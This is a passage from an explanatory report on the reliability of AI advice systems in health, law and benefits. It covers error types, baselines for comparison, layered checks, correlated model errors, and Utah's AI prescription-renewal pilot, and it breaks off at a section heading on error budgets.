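# Making AI advice systems reliable in use: realistic baselines, layered checks and monitoring

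## What an AI advice system is and how its advice goes wrong

An AI advice system uses a language model to tell someone what to do. The language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary prose. The system also includes the model's instructions, sources, checks, reviewers and interface. These determine what text the model receives, what happens to its answer and who sees it, so two services can run the same model and give advice of quite different quality.

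Some of these systems answer the public directly. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service, reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about matters such as tax, benefits and visas in two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for the British government's website. Others advise professionals. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, has built into its medical records. The model reads what the clinician types and returns green for no action, yellow for advice, or red for a warning that the clinician must review before continuing.

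Most of the measured evidence on AI advice systems comes from medicine. In law, tax and benefits, the evidence is mainly benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and individual cases.

### One question, from description to outcome

Suppose a woman in England has taken in her grandson after both his parents died, and she asks a benefits service whether she can get any money for him. A good answer would mention Guardian's Allowance, a UK payment for people bringing up a child whose parents have died.

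Everything the system does next depends on her description, and she may not know which facts matter. Her question may also contain a mistake. In *Can you trust AI?*, a test for the British consumer organisation Which?, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". The real allowance for this tax-free savings account was £20,000, but ChatGPT gave its advice without correcting the figure. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) warns that patients' questions can also be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, and that even typing errors make the answers worse.

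Many systems next search a collection of documents and pass the relevant passages to the model, a step called retrieval. The search can miss the right page, or the collection may not contain it. The GOV.UK chatbot draws only on current official guidance, but LITRG, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, cautions that it will sometimes have no answer and that its answers can be incomplete or wrong. Models can also fail on questions that depend on a document they don't have. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a legal exam with no access to sources. Two of the multiple-choice questions depended on the text of a particular 2014 resolution. No model answered one of them correctly, and only one model answered the other correctly.

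Then the model writes its answer. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared models' answers to questions like the grandmother's with official guidance. An answer from GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, contained two false statements: that a carer in her position qualifies only if she is the guardian of a child who has died, and that other benefits for the child would rule her out. A person who believed them would not apply.

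An automated check may inspect the answer before it goes out, and block it, send it back or attach a warning. Such checks can be triggered by the wrong cases. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, should show a crisis line to users at high risk of suicide. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

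Some systems also put a qualified person between the model and the user. That person can let a bad answer through or disregard a good one. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial of AI Consult in which experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with red alerts. The experts rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 in full, 573 in part and 232 not at all, and the experts considered 716 of those 1,000 decisions unjustified.

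When the grandmother decides what to do, even correct advice may depend on a step she never takes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined models' free-text answers to four written emergencies. In 60% of the answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient first had to check or report, and a frightened person may skip the check. Later tests with real users show that good models can give poor results when ordinary people use them, partly for reasons like this.

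The last step is the outcome, such as whether the money arrives. The outcome can be bad even when the advice was sound, for example if an office loses the form or an illness worsens despite the right drug, and bad advice may do no damage if a friend corrects it in time.

### Test scores, advice and outcomes

People use "accuracy" to mean three things that are separate in this chain: how well the model scores on test questions, how good the delivered advice is, and what happens to the person afterwards. A good result on one is only weak evidence of a good result on the next.

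The Colombian exam shows that a model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still write unreliable answers. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but when the same models had to write their answers, none scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness. This score doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right, because it mostly measures how closely the facts in an answer match those in an expert's reference answer, with a quarter of the weight on similarity of meaning. Still, only about half of the legal provisions that the models cited were correct. The two formats ranked the models almost identically, so a multiple-choice exam is a reasonable way to choose between models, though it is a poor way to estimate how often the chosen one will mislead somebody. Models whose written answers addressed the question most directly also tended to be less correct.

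Test format can also raise or lower a score. The Mount Sinai team reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. As Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out, that figure rests on four written cases, each in 16 variants, and on a format that forced the model to pick one of four letters. On an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency letter in none of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. On the original four cases, however, the six models they tested, which did not include ChatGPT Health, under-triaged more often in free text (50%) than in the original format (17%). Every free-text answer counted as under-triage advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the scorers had to classify as "within 24–48 hours". The 51.6% figure is therefore unsafe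 to quote as the product's error rate, although the individual failures behind it deserve attention.

The Kenyan trial measured advice and outcomes in the same clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma) to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed 9,347 patients. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had the tool. The same was true of the treatment plan. Yet treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

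So the trial supports the claim that care improved on paper, but it doesn't settle whether patients were healthier. Failures were too rare to tell, and a co-author told Michigan Public (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to do so. Most services will never run a study that large, so they will have to judge themselves mainly on the quality of their advice.

### Omission, commission and severity

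Advice can contain errors of commission, which are wrong or harmful recommendations, and errors of omission, which leave out something the person needed to hear. The Open Data Institute found an error of commission in a small Llama model's answer, which stated that a parent must get a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Omissions appeared when Which? put legal questions to chatbots, and the answers often lacked a warning to seek professional advice.

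An error's severity is separate from its type. An error is serious if following the advice could cause lasting or severe harm, and an omission can qualify when the person treats an incomplete answer as complete. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) scores both type and severity. It uses 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists and lists thousands of actions a doctor might take. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is a commission. Ratings of 4 to 6 count as neither. Errors are graver the further the rating is from 5, and only actions that all three physicians placed in the top category of harm counted as severe.

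By this rule, recent models and specialised clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of those errors were omissions. That share is probably somewhat inflated, because the automated grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the missing items were counselling and follow-up. But the pattern recurs in *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, where all six models scored higher for omission harm than for commission harm. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for commission and 1.13 for omission, so it would have done very well on a test for false statements alone.

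Omissions are also harder to catch in use. A reader can look up a suspicious claim, but an incomplete answer looks complete to anyone who does not already know what is missing.

Average accuracy doesn't show any of this, because it counts a misstated office opening time and a missed heart attack as one error each. The example advice line is an invented service that handles 50,000 conversations a month. Version A gives a wrong answer in 2% of them, or 1,000 conversations, and 5 of those errors are serious. Version B is wrong in only 1%, or 500 conversations, but 50 of those errors are serious. B is more accurate, at 99% against 98%, but it puts ten times as many people at risk of severe harm. A small test may well miss the problem. B makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, so the chance that 500 randomly chosen test questions produce none is 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61%.

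The model's own confidence is little help in finding these cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 answers in which a chatbot rated an emergency as less urgent than it was. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23, but they also did so in nearly 96% of all answers that included a confidence rating.

### What reliability engineering offers

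Engineers have long built dependable machines out of parts that fail. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) applies these engineering methods to language models, using a toy problem about stacking blocks as its running example. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-4, a model now several generations old, produced a valid plan for 40 of 100 such problems on the first attempt. When a separate program checked each plan against the rules and sent any faults back to the same model for revision, 88 of the final plans were valid.

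Unlike blocks, however, advice mostly lacks exact rules. A program can check a claim deadline or a maximum dose, but no program can certify that a treatment plan leaves nothing out. When GPT-4 served as a weaker checker in the same experiment, it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans.

Where no single check is good enough, designers put several in a row. The best-known picture of this idea is the "Swiss cheese" model, which the psychologist James Reason developed over about ten years with help from John Wreathall (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020, *Good and bad reasons*). Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares each defence to a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but harm can follow when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. In an advice system, each slice is a layer, meaning one automated or human check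 that can stop or correct a bad answer.

Reason traces the holes to two causes. Active failures are mistakes by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a reviewer who approves a wrong dose. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by earlier decisions, and they can go years without causing harm. In an advice service, they might include an outdated page in the document collection, an instruction to keep answers under 100 words, or a rota that gives a reviewer 30 seconds per case. Reason puts more weight on latent conditions than on blaming the reviewer because managers can find and fix these conditions before anyone is harmed.

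Engineers also keep measuring failure rates after a product enters service. Advice systems need this at least as much. Tests before launch estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested, as Samani and Atkeson note, and a model update can change that reliability.

The analogy has one large limit, which is that language models' errors are neither random nor independent. Many hardware faults occur more or less at random, and a worn valve in one pump doesn't affect the pump beside it. If two checks were independent in this way, the chance of a bad answer getting past both would be the product of their miss rates. Perneger's *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) describes the metaphor as one of holes that open and close at random, but Reason himself observed that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns. A language model's errors can follow a strict pattern, so a model that has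 the Guardian's Allowance rule wrong may repeat the mistake to every grandparent who asks. An error rate of one in 1,000 can then mean that the advice almost always fails a small group of people and almost never fails anyone else.

Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. When models in the Colombian exam got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Using better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more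 between accurate models and between models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

The overlap is only partial. Wu and colleagues got better medical advice from teams of models from different companies than from one company's models reviewing their own work, as long as a strong model made the final decision. A second layer can therefore still help, but its score when tested alone will usually overstate how much it adds. To measure its real contribution, a service has to run both layers on the same cases, with known right answers, and count the bad answers that get past both.

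## Choosing what to compare the system with

A provider that knows how often its system gives seriously wrong advice still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. The answer depends largely on the baseline, meaning the quality of the advice or care the same people would have had without the system. A system that makes a serious error in 2% of conversations would be worse than the baseline for somebody with a good solicitor, but probably better for somebody who would otherwise have guessed.

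Possible comparators include doing nothing, a web search, a friend, an overworked generalist, the usual professional service, and an ideal specialist with the full file and plenty of time. Benchmarks often use a standard close to the ideal specialist, because they score answers against what experts would have written. This helps find a system's faults, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether people should have the system, since few of them would otherwise see such a specialist.

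In *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, McNeilly, a business-school professor, proposes comparing AI with the "Best Available Human Option", meaning the person somebody could really have turned to, given the cost, time and expertise available. McNeilly asked an AI for advice when neighbours disagreed about how to split the bill for repaving a road, because a lawyer would have cost about as much as the repaving. The proposal has exceptions for fields such as air safety and criminal sentencing, where people tolerate very little error. It is a little narrow, because many people's real alternative is not a human.

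### What users would have done instead

The simplest way to find out what people would do without an advice system is to ask them. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care / NHS 111 Patient Experience Survey, England* (2022) asked callers to NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent health problems, what they would have done without it. Of those who answered, about four in five would have contacted a professional service: 35.5% primary care, 26.2% an emergency department and 19.1% the ambulance service. Another 12.1% would have contacted someone else, and 7.1% nobody.

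In financial advice, by contrast, regulated advisers reach just 9% of UK adults, according to Abdi (2026) in *FCA flags access and diversity gaps in advice market*. In New Zealand, *Access to advice Consumer research findings*, from the financial markets regulator (FMA), lists a preference for informal sources and worries about cost among the reasons people go without an adviser. A service therefore needs a baseline from its own field.

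The baseline can also differ between users of the same product. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 14% said they did so because they could not pay for a doctor's visit. The figure was 32% in households earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% in those earning $180,000 or more. Many users consulted AI as well as a doctor, with 59% using it to do their own research before seeing one. For them, the comparison is between a doctor alone and a doctor whose patient has already read an AI's answer.

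In the same survey, 55% of these recent users had used AI tools built into web searches, such as Google's summaries. A test of the web-search baseline should therefore let people search as they do now, with those summaries left in.

What people say they would have done is only a rough guide. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Winter Insight*, the switch to NHS 111 significantly increased total contacts with urgent care but hardly changed contacts with other urgent and emergency services, apart from a small rise in ambulance incidents. Some callers who said they would have gone to an emergency department might therefore have stayed at home. The evidence is old and concerns a change from one arrangement to another, so it doesn't refute the survey, but a service would be wise to check stated alternatives against behaviour. It can ask users what they would otherwise do before they see the advice,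 then contact a sample a week later to ask whom they consulted.

### How well the alternatives perform

A baseline requires knowing what people would have used instead of the system and how often that alternative fails. Many fields have never measured this failure rate.

Medicine has some figures for people who decide alone. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of how accurately people and software judge whether and where to seek care. Accuracy ranged from 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople and from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models, all of them now old. There is less evidence about advice from friends. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 participants, of advice on everyday well-being questions. Experts ranked language models' advice above the top-voted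 replies on Reddit, a discussion site. But the ranking doesn't give an error rate, and strangers on Reddit, unlike friends, don't know the person asking.

Professional advice leaves records, so regulators can audit it. The *Assessing Suitability Review*, by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, examined 1,142 pieces of pension and investment advice from 656 firms. It rated 93.1% suitable, 4.3% unsuitable and 2.5% unclear.

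*Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013), an earlier review by the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, used test clients and found worse results. A research firm sent volunteers to six banks and building societies to ask about investing £30,000 to £40,000. The volunteers answered the advisers' questions based on their real circumstances and secretly recorded the meetings. In 11% of 231 visits the advice was unsuitable, and in another 15% the adviser gathered too little information to tell whether it was suitable.

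The two reviews cover different firms and years, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the difference between the methods. But the recordings show that a file can make an adviser's work look better than it was. One adviser told a customer that the money could come out after three years, then entered a 20-year investment term to get round the firm's controls. The written report repeated the false term, so an auditor who read only the file would have judged the advice as if the customer were investing for 20 years.

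Audit results also depend on which files the auditor picks and what counts as a failure. The Australian regulator, ASIC (2025), found that 62 of 100 files on setting up a self-managed pension fund did not show that the adviser had met the legal duty to act in the client's best interests. ASIC had used risk indicators to choose those files, so 62% is not the failure rate of Australian advisers. ASIC's earlier review, *SMSF advice needs significant improvement* (2018), used a random sample of 250 files, and 91% failed. Those failures included poor record-keeping as well as advice likely to do real financial damage, so neither figure measures the rate of serious errors.

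Human baselines also change over time, so a system that beats an old baseline might do worse than a current one. In the *AS Advice Quality Index 2026* (2026), an analysis of 9,315 advice files by the Australian compliance consultancy Assured Support, the share of files rated poor or very poor fell from 20.9% to 10.0% over six financial years.

A fairer comparison gives people and machines the same cases and doesn't tell the graders who wrote each answer. Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, which collected answers in July 2025, is a good example. Lawyers from a US firm had two weeks to answer about 200 research questions using any tool except generative AI. Four AI products received the same questions. At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer without knowing whether a lawyer or an AI product had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the marks, the quality of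 the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

The lawyers scored 69% and the AI products 74% to 78%. The products beat the lawyers on three quarters of the questions, by an average of 31 percentage points, while the lawyers' winning margin averaged 9 points. But the lawyers had fewer scores of zero. They were often right but lost marks because their short answers left out parts of the reference answer, which clients may not have missed. People running a service who care mostly about serious errors would want a count of dangerously wrong answers, which a weighted average doesn't provide. Vendors could also withdraw their products before publication, which may have kept weaker results out.

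Scoring that rewards length is a problem in medicine too. In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, an OpenAI model named the correct diagnosis first in 67.1% of 76 real emergency cases, using only the information available when the patient arrived. Two senior physicians did so in 55.3% and 50.0%. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd calls this the study's strongest experiment, but points out that the AI's lead in the other experiments was largest where the marking most rewarded long lists.

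All of these methods need experts who agree on what a good answer is. If two specialists would often give opposite advice, some of a system's "errors" are only differences of opinion. A service can measure agreement by having several experts rate the same answers separately before it relies on their ratings.

### The harm of doing nothing

NOHARM, the medical benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures one comparator that most studies leave out. Its 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, come from written requests that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, rewritten so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists also chose ten changes to each case description, such as an extra item of medical history, that did not change the right advice. These 1,000 variants test whether a system gets distracted, and every model did worse on them.

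To build the scoring list, the team asked eight language models for good and bad actions in each case, then merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale. For 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, the three ratings fell within a three-point span. That is good agreement for medical judgement, although this measure treats a 7 and a 9 as agreement.

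Wu and colleagues then scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing and so can cause harm only by omission. This adviser left potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. Even the worst AI system had about a third fewer such cases than this adviser, and the best had over 90% fewer.

The automated grader is strict about implied actions, which raises the systems' rates but can't raise the rate for an empty answer. The true gap may therefore be wider.

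Other limits make the percentages hard to apply elsewhere. The team picked cases that were clinically significant enough to test, so doing nothing would probably be less dangerous across everyday questions than in these cases. They added missing details to some cases, which may have helped the models, and allowed only a single written exchange. Most of the raters worked at academic hospitals. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates of harm in real clinics.

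Each of these patients already had a doctor who was worried enough to write to a specialist and would presumably have done something while waiting. Beating the 37% figure for doing nothing is therefore a weak test. Generalist physicians are the more realistic comparison, and in the team's separate randomized study they scored below leading models on the same cases.

### Utah's comparison with ordinary prescription renewals

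Utah's state government has already used a realistic baseline in a regulatory decision. The company Doctronic runs a pilot there in which AI renews prescriptions for long-term medicines. Critics objected that the AI can see which drugs a patient has collected, through a dispensing record called Surescripts, but not the patient's full medical record. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to require the pilot to have access to the full record.

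The Office accepts that the full record is better. It may contain a recent kidney test, falling blood pressure, a pregnancy, or a hospital's note that the patient should stop the drug. The Office then describes how clinicians in America really decide on renewals:

- Emergency clinicians often have no previous relationship with the patient, and may rely on Surescripts or on what the patient remembers.
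- In primary care, a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little review of recent tests.
- Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they usually don't have.
- A Utah pharmacist can provide an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

On this evidence, the Office concludes that requiring a full record would hold AI to a "standard not currently met by several conventional channels".

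It also explains why the comparison is incomplete. An emergency clinician can examine the patient and take their blood pressure, and a local pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face. A text exchange with an AI offers none of this. A full record matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's pilot covers, because the right dose can depend on how the patient's kidney function or blood pressure has changed since the last visit.

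Another gap is that the Office compares the information people have when they renew a prescription, but not how often they make the wrong decision. It concedes that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review each renewal are limited. Even with little information, a clinician may make few mistakes, and fewer than an AI would with the same information.

The Office's main reassurance is that the pilot's list of about 190 medicines already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the memorandum it proposes requiring current laboratory results for two blood thinners and an antiplatelet drug on that list, and a blood test for a diuretic. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. So the missing record did matter for at least some of the permitted drugs.

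The case for the pilot is stronger for people who have no doctor. An estimated 22.1% of Utah adults are in this group, and their alternative to the pilot may be running out of medicine. The Office cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Nobody yet knows how many of the pilot's users have no doctor, and the Office says that self-selection among users is one reason it can't yet say with confidence how safe the pilot is.

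Its recommendation would help to learn about the baseline while the service runs. Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their record or take a free telehealth appointment, and record why any of them refuse, such as having no previous provider. This would take little effort, and physicians check every renewal in the pilot's first phase.

### Working out a baseline for the example advice line

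The example advice line shows how these pieces fit together. Its figures are again invented, and they replace those of the two versions compared earlier. The line handles 50,000 conversations a month. Of these, 50% come from people who would otherwise have searched the web, with a serious error 4% of the time. Another 30% come from people who would have done nothing, which risks lasting or severe harm in 5% of their cases. The remaining 20% come from people who would have seen a professional, whose advice contains a serious error 1% of the time.

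The baseline is the average of these rates, weighted by the size of each group:

(0.5 × 4%) + (0.3 × 5%) + (0.2 × 1%) = 3.7%

Suppose that the model makes serious errors in 2% of conversations in every group.

| Without the system, users would have | Conversations a month | Serious errors without it | Serious errors with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| searched the web | 25,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 fewer |
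| done nothing | 15,000 | 750 | 300 | 450 fewer |
| seen a professional | 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 more |
| All users | 50,000 | 1,850 | 1,000 | 850 fewer |

The service prevents 850 serious errors a month overall, but it doubles the number among people who would have seen a professional. If it could identify those people and persuade them to see the professional, the monthly total would fall from 1,000 to 900. Asking "who would you normally go to about this?" at the start of a conversation might identify many of them.

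The result is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it, and the least certain are usually those for people who never reach a professional. If doing nothing were dangerous in only 1% of cases, the baseline would drop to 2.5%, and the system would still have a lower rate of serious errors. If web searches also led to serious errors in only 2% of cases, the baseline would be 1.5%, and the same system would add 250 serious errors a month. A team that has guessed these rates should try several plausible values before it relies on the result.

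Error rates also probably differ between groups, so using a single rate for all of them is only a convenient assumption. People who would otherwise have paid for a professional may have harder problems, on which both the professional and the model do worse, so each group needs its own test cases.

### Objections to a realistic baseline

One objection is that a realistic baseline excuses poor service. If a council closes its advice desk, more residents will have nowhere to go, so the baseline will fall and a mediocre chatbot will look like an improvement. This is a serious concern when the organisation judging the system also controls the alternative. However, the baseline only measures whether people are better off today with the system than without it, not what they are owed. A public body can fix the baseline at its level before any cuts, compare the chatbot with the human advisers the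 same money would buy, and set a higher target for the system to reach later. But the fact that a better service ought to exist doesn't justify withholding a system that would prevent harm now.

AI may also draw people away from better care. Among the recent users surveyed by Gallup, 14% said AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the previous 30 days. The question, quoted in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, asked about a provider "you otherwise would have seen", so the baseline for these people was the professional care they skipped. Some of the visits may have been unnecessary, but we can't tell from the survey. Still, in a KFF poll that PBS reported, about 8 in 10 US adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, compared with about 3 in 10 who had sought it from AI.

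The calculation should include people who use the service instead of seeing a professional, because the average can hide harm to them. Suppose their share of the example line's users grows while the ratio of people who would have searched for information to people who would have done nothing stays the same. The service still reduces serious errors overall until that share passes about 70%, but long before then it could be harming thousands of people who had a good alternative. A service should therefore report results for this group separately and give its members a reason to keep their appointments. It should also ask again after launch what users would otherwise have done, since a convenient service may attract people who would never have used it at first.

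One system can also repeat the same error at scale, as in the Guardian's Allowance example, whereas some of 200 human advisers would have known the rule. Human firms can do this too. In April 2025, ASIC secured an A$11 million penalty against a firm over "cookie cutter" advice that led clients to set up pension funds to buy property. If somebody notices the system's error, a single correction can stop it for everyone, while retraining 200 advisers takes longer. Matching the baseline on average is therefore not enough, and the service has to compare error rates topic by topic, particularly where many people rely on the same rule.

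The last objection is that nobody is clearly accountable. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the limit lifted for renewal decisions, because the company was in practice exercising clinical judgement. This is the right way to answer the objection, because a regulator or customer can settle before the service opens who pays, who investigates and who must correct the advice.

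A low error rate can't substitute for such an arrangement, because it doesn't help the people who still receive bad advice. The baseline again differs between users. Those who would have searched the web or done nothing had little prospect of compensation, while those who would have seen a professional could have complained to a regulator or sued. In the example line, these are also the people whose advice gets worse.

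## Deciding what the system may advise on and how much error to allow

In the example advice line, people who would otherwise have seen a professional now get worse advice. Before launch, the provider can address this by keeping the system away from questions it handles badly and setting a limit on serious errors in its other answers. Both steps depend on knowing what could go wrong, so the provider starts by listing the hazards.

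### Listing the hazards

For each kind of question, the team writes down what wrong or missing advice could hurt someone, who it would hurt, how badly and how often, and whether anyone would notice in time. Engineers call this a failure mode and effects analysis. Three invented rows show what it might look like.

| Question | What goes wrong | Who is hurt, and how badly | How often | Would anyone notice in time? |
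|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I renew my blood thinner? | The system agrees without learning of a new stomach ulcer | The patient, through severe bleeding | Rarely, since few patients develop an ulcer between renewals | Perhaps a pharmacist, otherwise nobody until the bleeding starts |
| Can I get money for the grandson I am raising? | The answer gives a false condition for Guardian's Allowance | The family, which may go without the payment for years | Almost every time, if the model has the rule wrong | Probably not, because no official sees a claim that nobody makes |
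| How do I challenge my dismissal? | The answer explains the procedure but omits the deadline | The worker, who loses the right to claim | Unknown before testing | Only if a union or adviser sees the case before the deadline |

Many teams rate each hazard's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. The product can mislead because a hazard rated 10 for severity and 2 for each of the others scores 40, the same as one rated 2 for severity, 4 for frequency and 5 for difficulty of detection. It is safer to sort hazards by severity first, then estimate how many people each would hurt.

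That estimate can change the order of the list. Suppose 4,000 people a month ask about a common topic, the system gets it seriously wrong 0.5% of the time, and somebody catches nine in ten of those errors. Two people a month are left with uncorrected bad advice. If only 100 people a month ask about a rarer topic, but the system gets it seriously wrong 5% of the time and nobody notices, five people a month are left with bad advice.

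The people who see the failures at work are often best placed to fill in the table, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the state's prescription pilot only once it was live. In April the board asked the state to suspend the pilot, warning that patients who keep renewing a drug without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Its chair, Alan Smith, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer or another cause of internal bleeding. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, also warned of overdue laboratory tests, new side effects and interactions with newly prescribed drugs.

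State officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. But flecainide, the heart-rhythm drug, stayed on the list after that review, and the state proposed removing it only after members of its medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. A few meetings with likely critics before launch might have revealed the problem sooner.

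### Scope as the cheapest safeguard

A provider that excludes a topic doesn't have to detect each bad answer on it. The exclusion also costs almost nothing per conversation if something other than the model enforces it. Samani and Atkeson call the range of options open to a model its "latitude", and note that a system can restrict latitude only if it can enforce the permitted choices independently. Telling the model not to discuss a drug is weaker than using a few lines of ordinary code to compare the drug's name with a list.

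In Utah's pilot, the system may do only what is on a list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew only the drugs in an attached schedule, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. If the pharmacy database shows a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

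The list of about 190 maintenance drugs excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The laboratory exclusion shows the reasoning most clearly, because if the safe dose depends on a blood test that the system can't access, even careful questioning won't supply the result.

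The memorandum also proposes conditions for some drugs that stay on the list. Before each renewal of the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, or of clopidogrel, which stops platelets from clumping, the AI would have to ask about:

- signs of bleeding, such as unusual bruising, black stools or blood in the urine
- neurological symptoms that might point to bleeding in the brain
- newly started aspirin or anti-inflammatory painkillers
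- recent or planned invasive procedures

A single "yes" would send the request to a doctor. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90. Under the memorandum, the AI could not renew short tapering courses of steroids, and people on long-term prednisone would have to see a doctor at day 60 and every three months after that.

These conditions keep useful drugs available, but they depend on what patients know and report. A patient with an ulcer that has not yet caused symptoms will truthfully answer "no" to the bleeding questions, so the scheduled visits matter too. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reported that several drugs had come off the list by July, including one for irregular heartbeats, but slides that the state prepared for the licensing board mention only one removal.

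Drug-by-drug rules also leave gaps. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* includes ticagrelor, another drug that acts on platelets, but the memorandum's proposal doesn't name it. The formulary also includes both apixaban and ibuprofen, so a patient could ask for two permitted drugs that are dangerous together. A list of permitted drugs can't detect that combination, although the AI has to check for interactions and the proposed questions would catch a newly started painkiller. A team can reduce such gaps by writing rules for hazards, such as "any drug that raises the risk of bleeding", and then working out which drugs each rule covers.

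Scope is harder to enforce for legal or benefits advice than for drug advice, because users' questions don't include a drug name that code can look up. A grandmother who starts by asking about an allowance may go on to ask whether a claim could affect her grandson's immigration status. The service has to recognise that the subject has changed, and it may miss this. It can still limit what the system does within a topic, for example by letting it explain how an appeal works but not advise anyone to drop one.

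Providers will also probably want to widen a system's scope once it seems to work. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes a commentary in which the health-policy scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", where a vendor changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. Good results with blood-pressure pills would be weak evidence that the system can handle injectables safely, since injectables have hazards of their own. Each addition needs its own rows in the hazard table.

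### Service level objectives and error budgets

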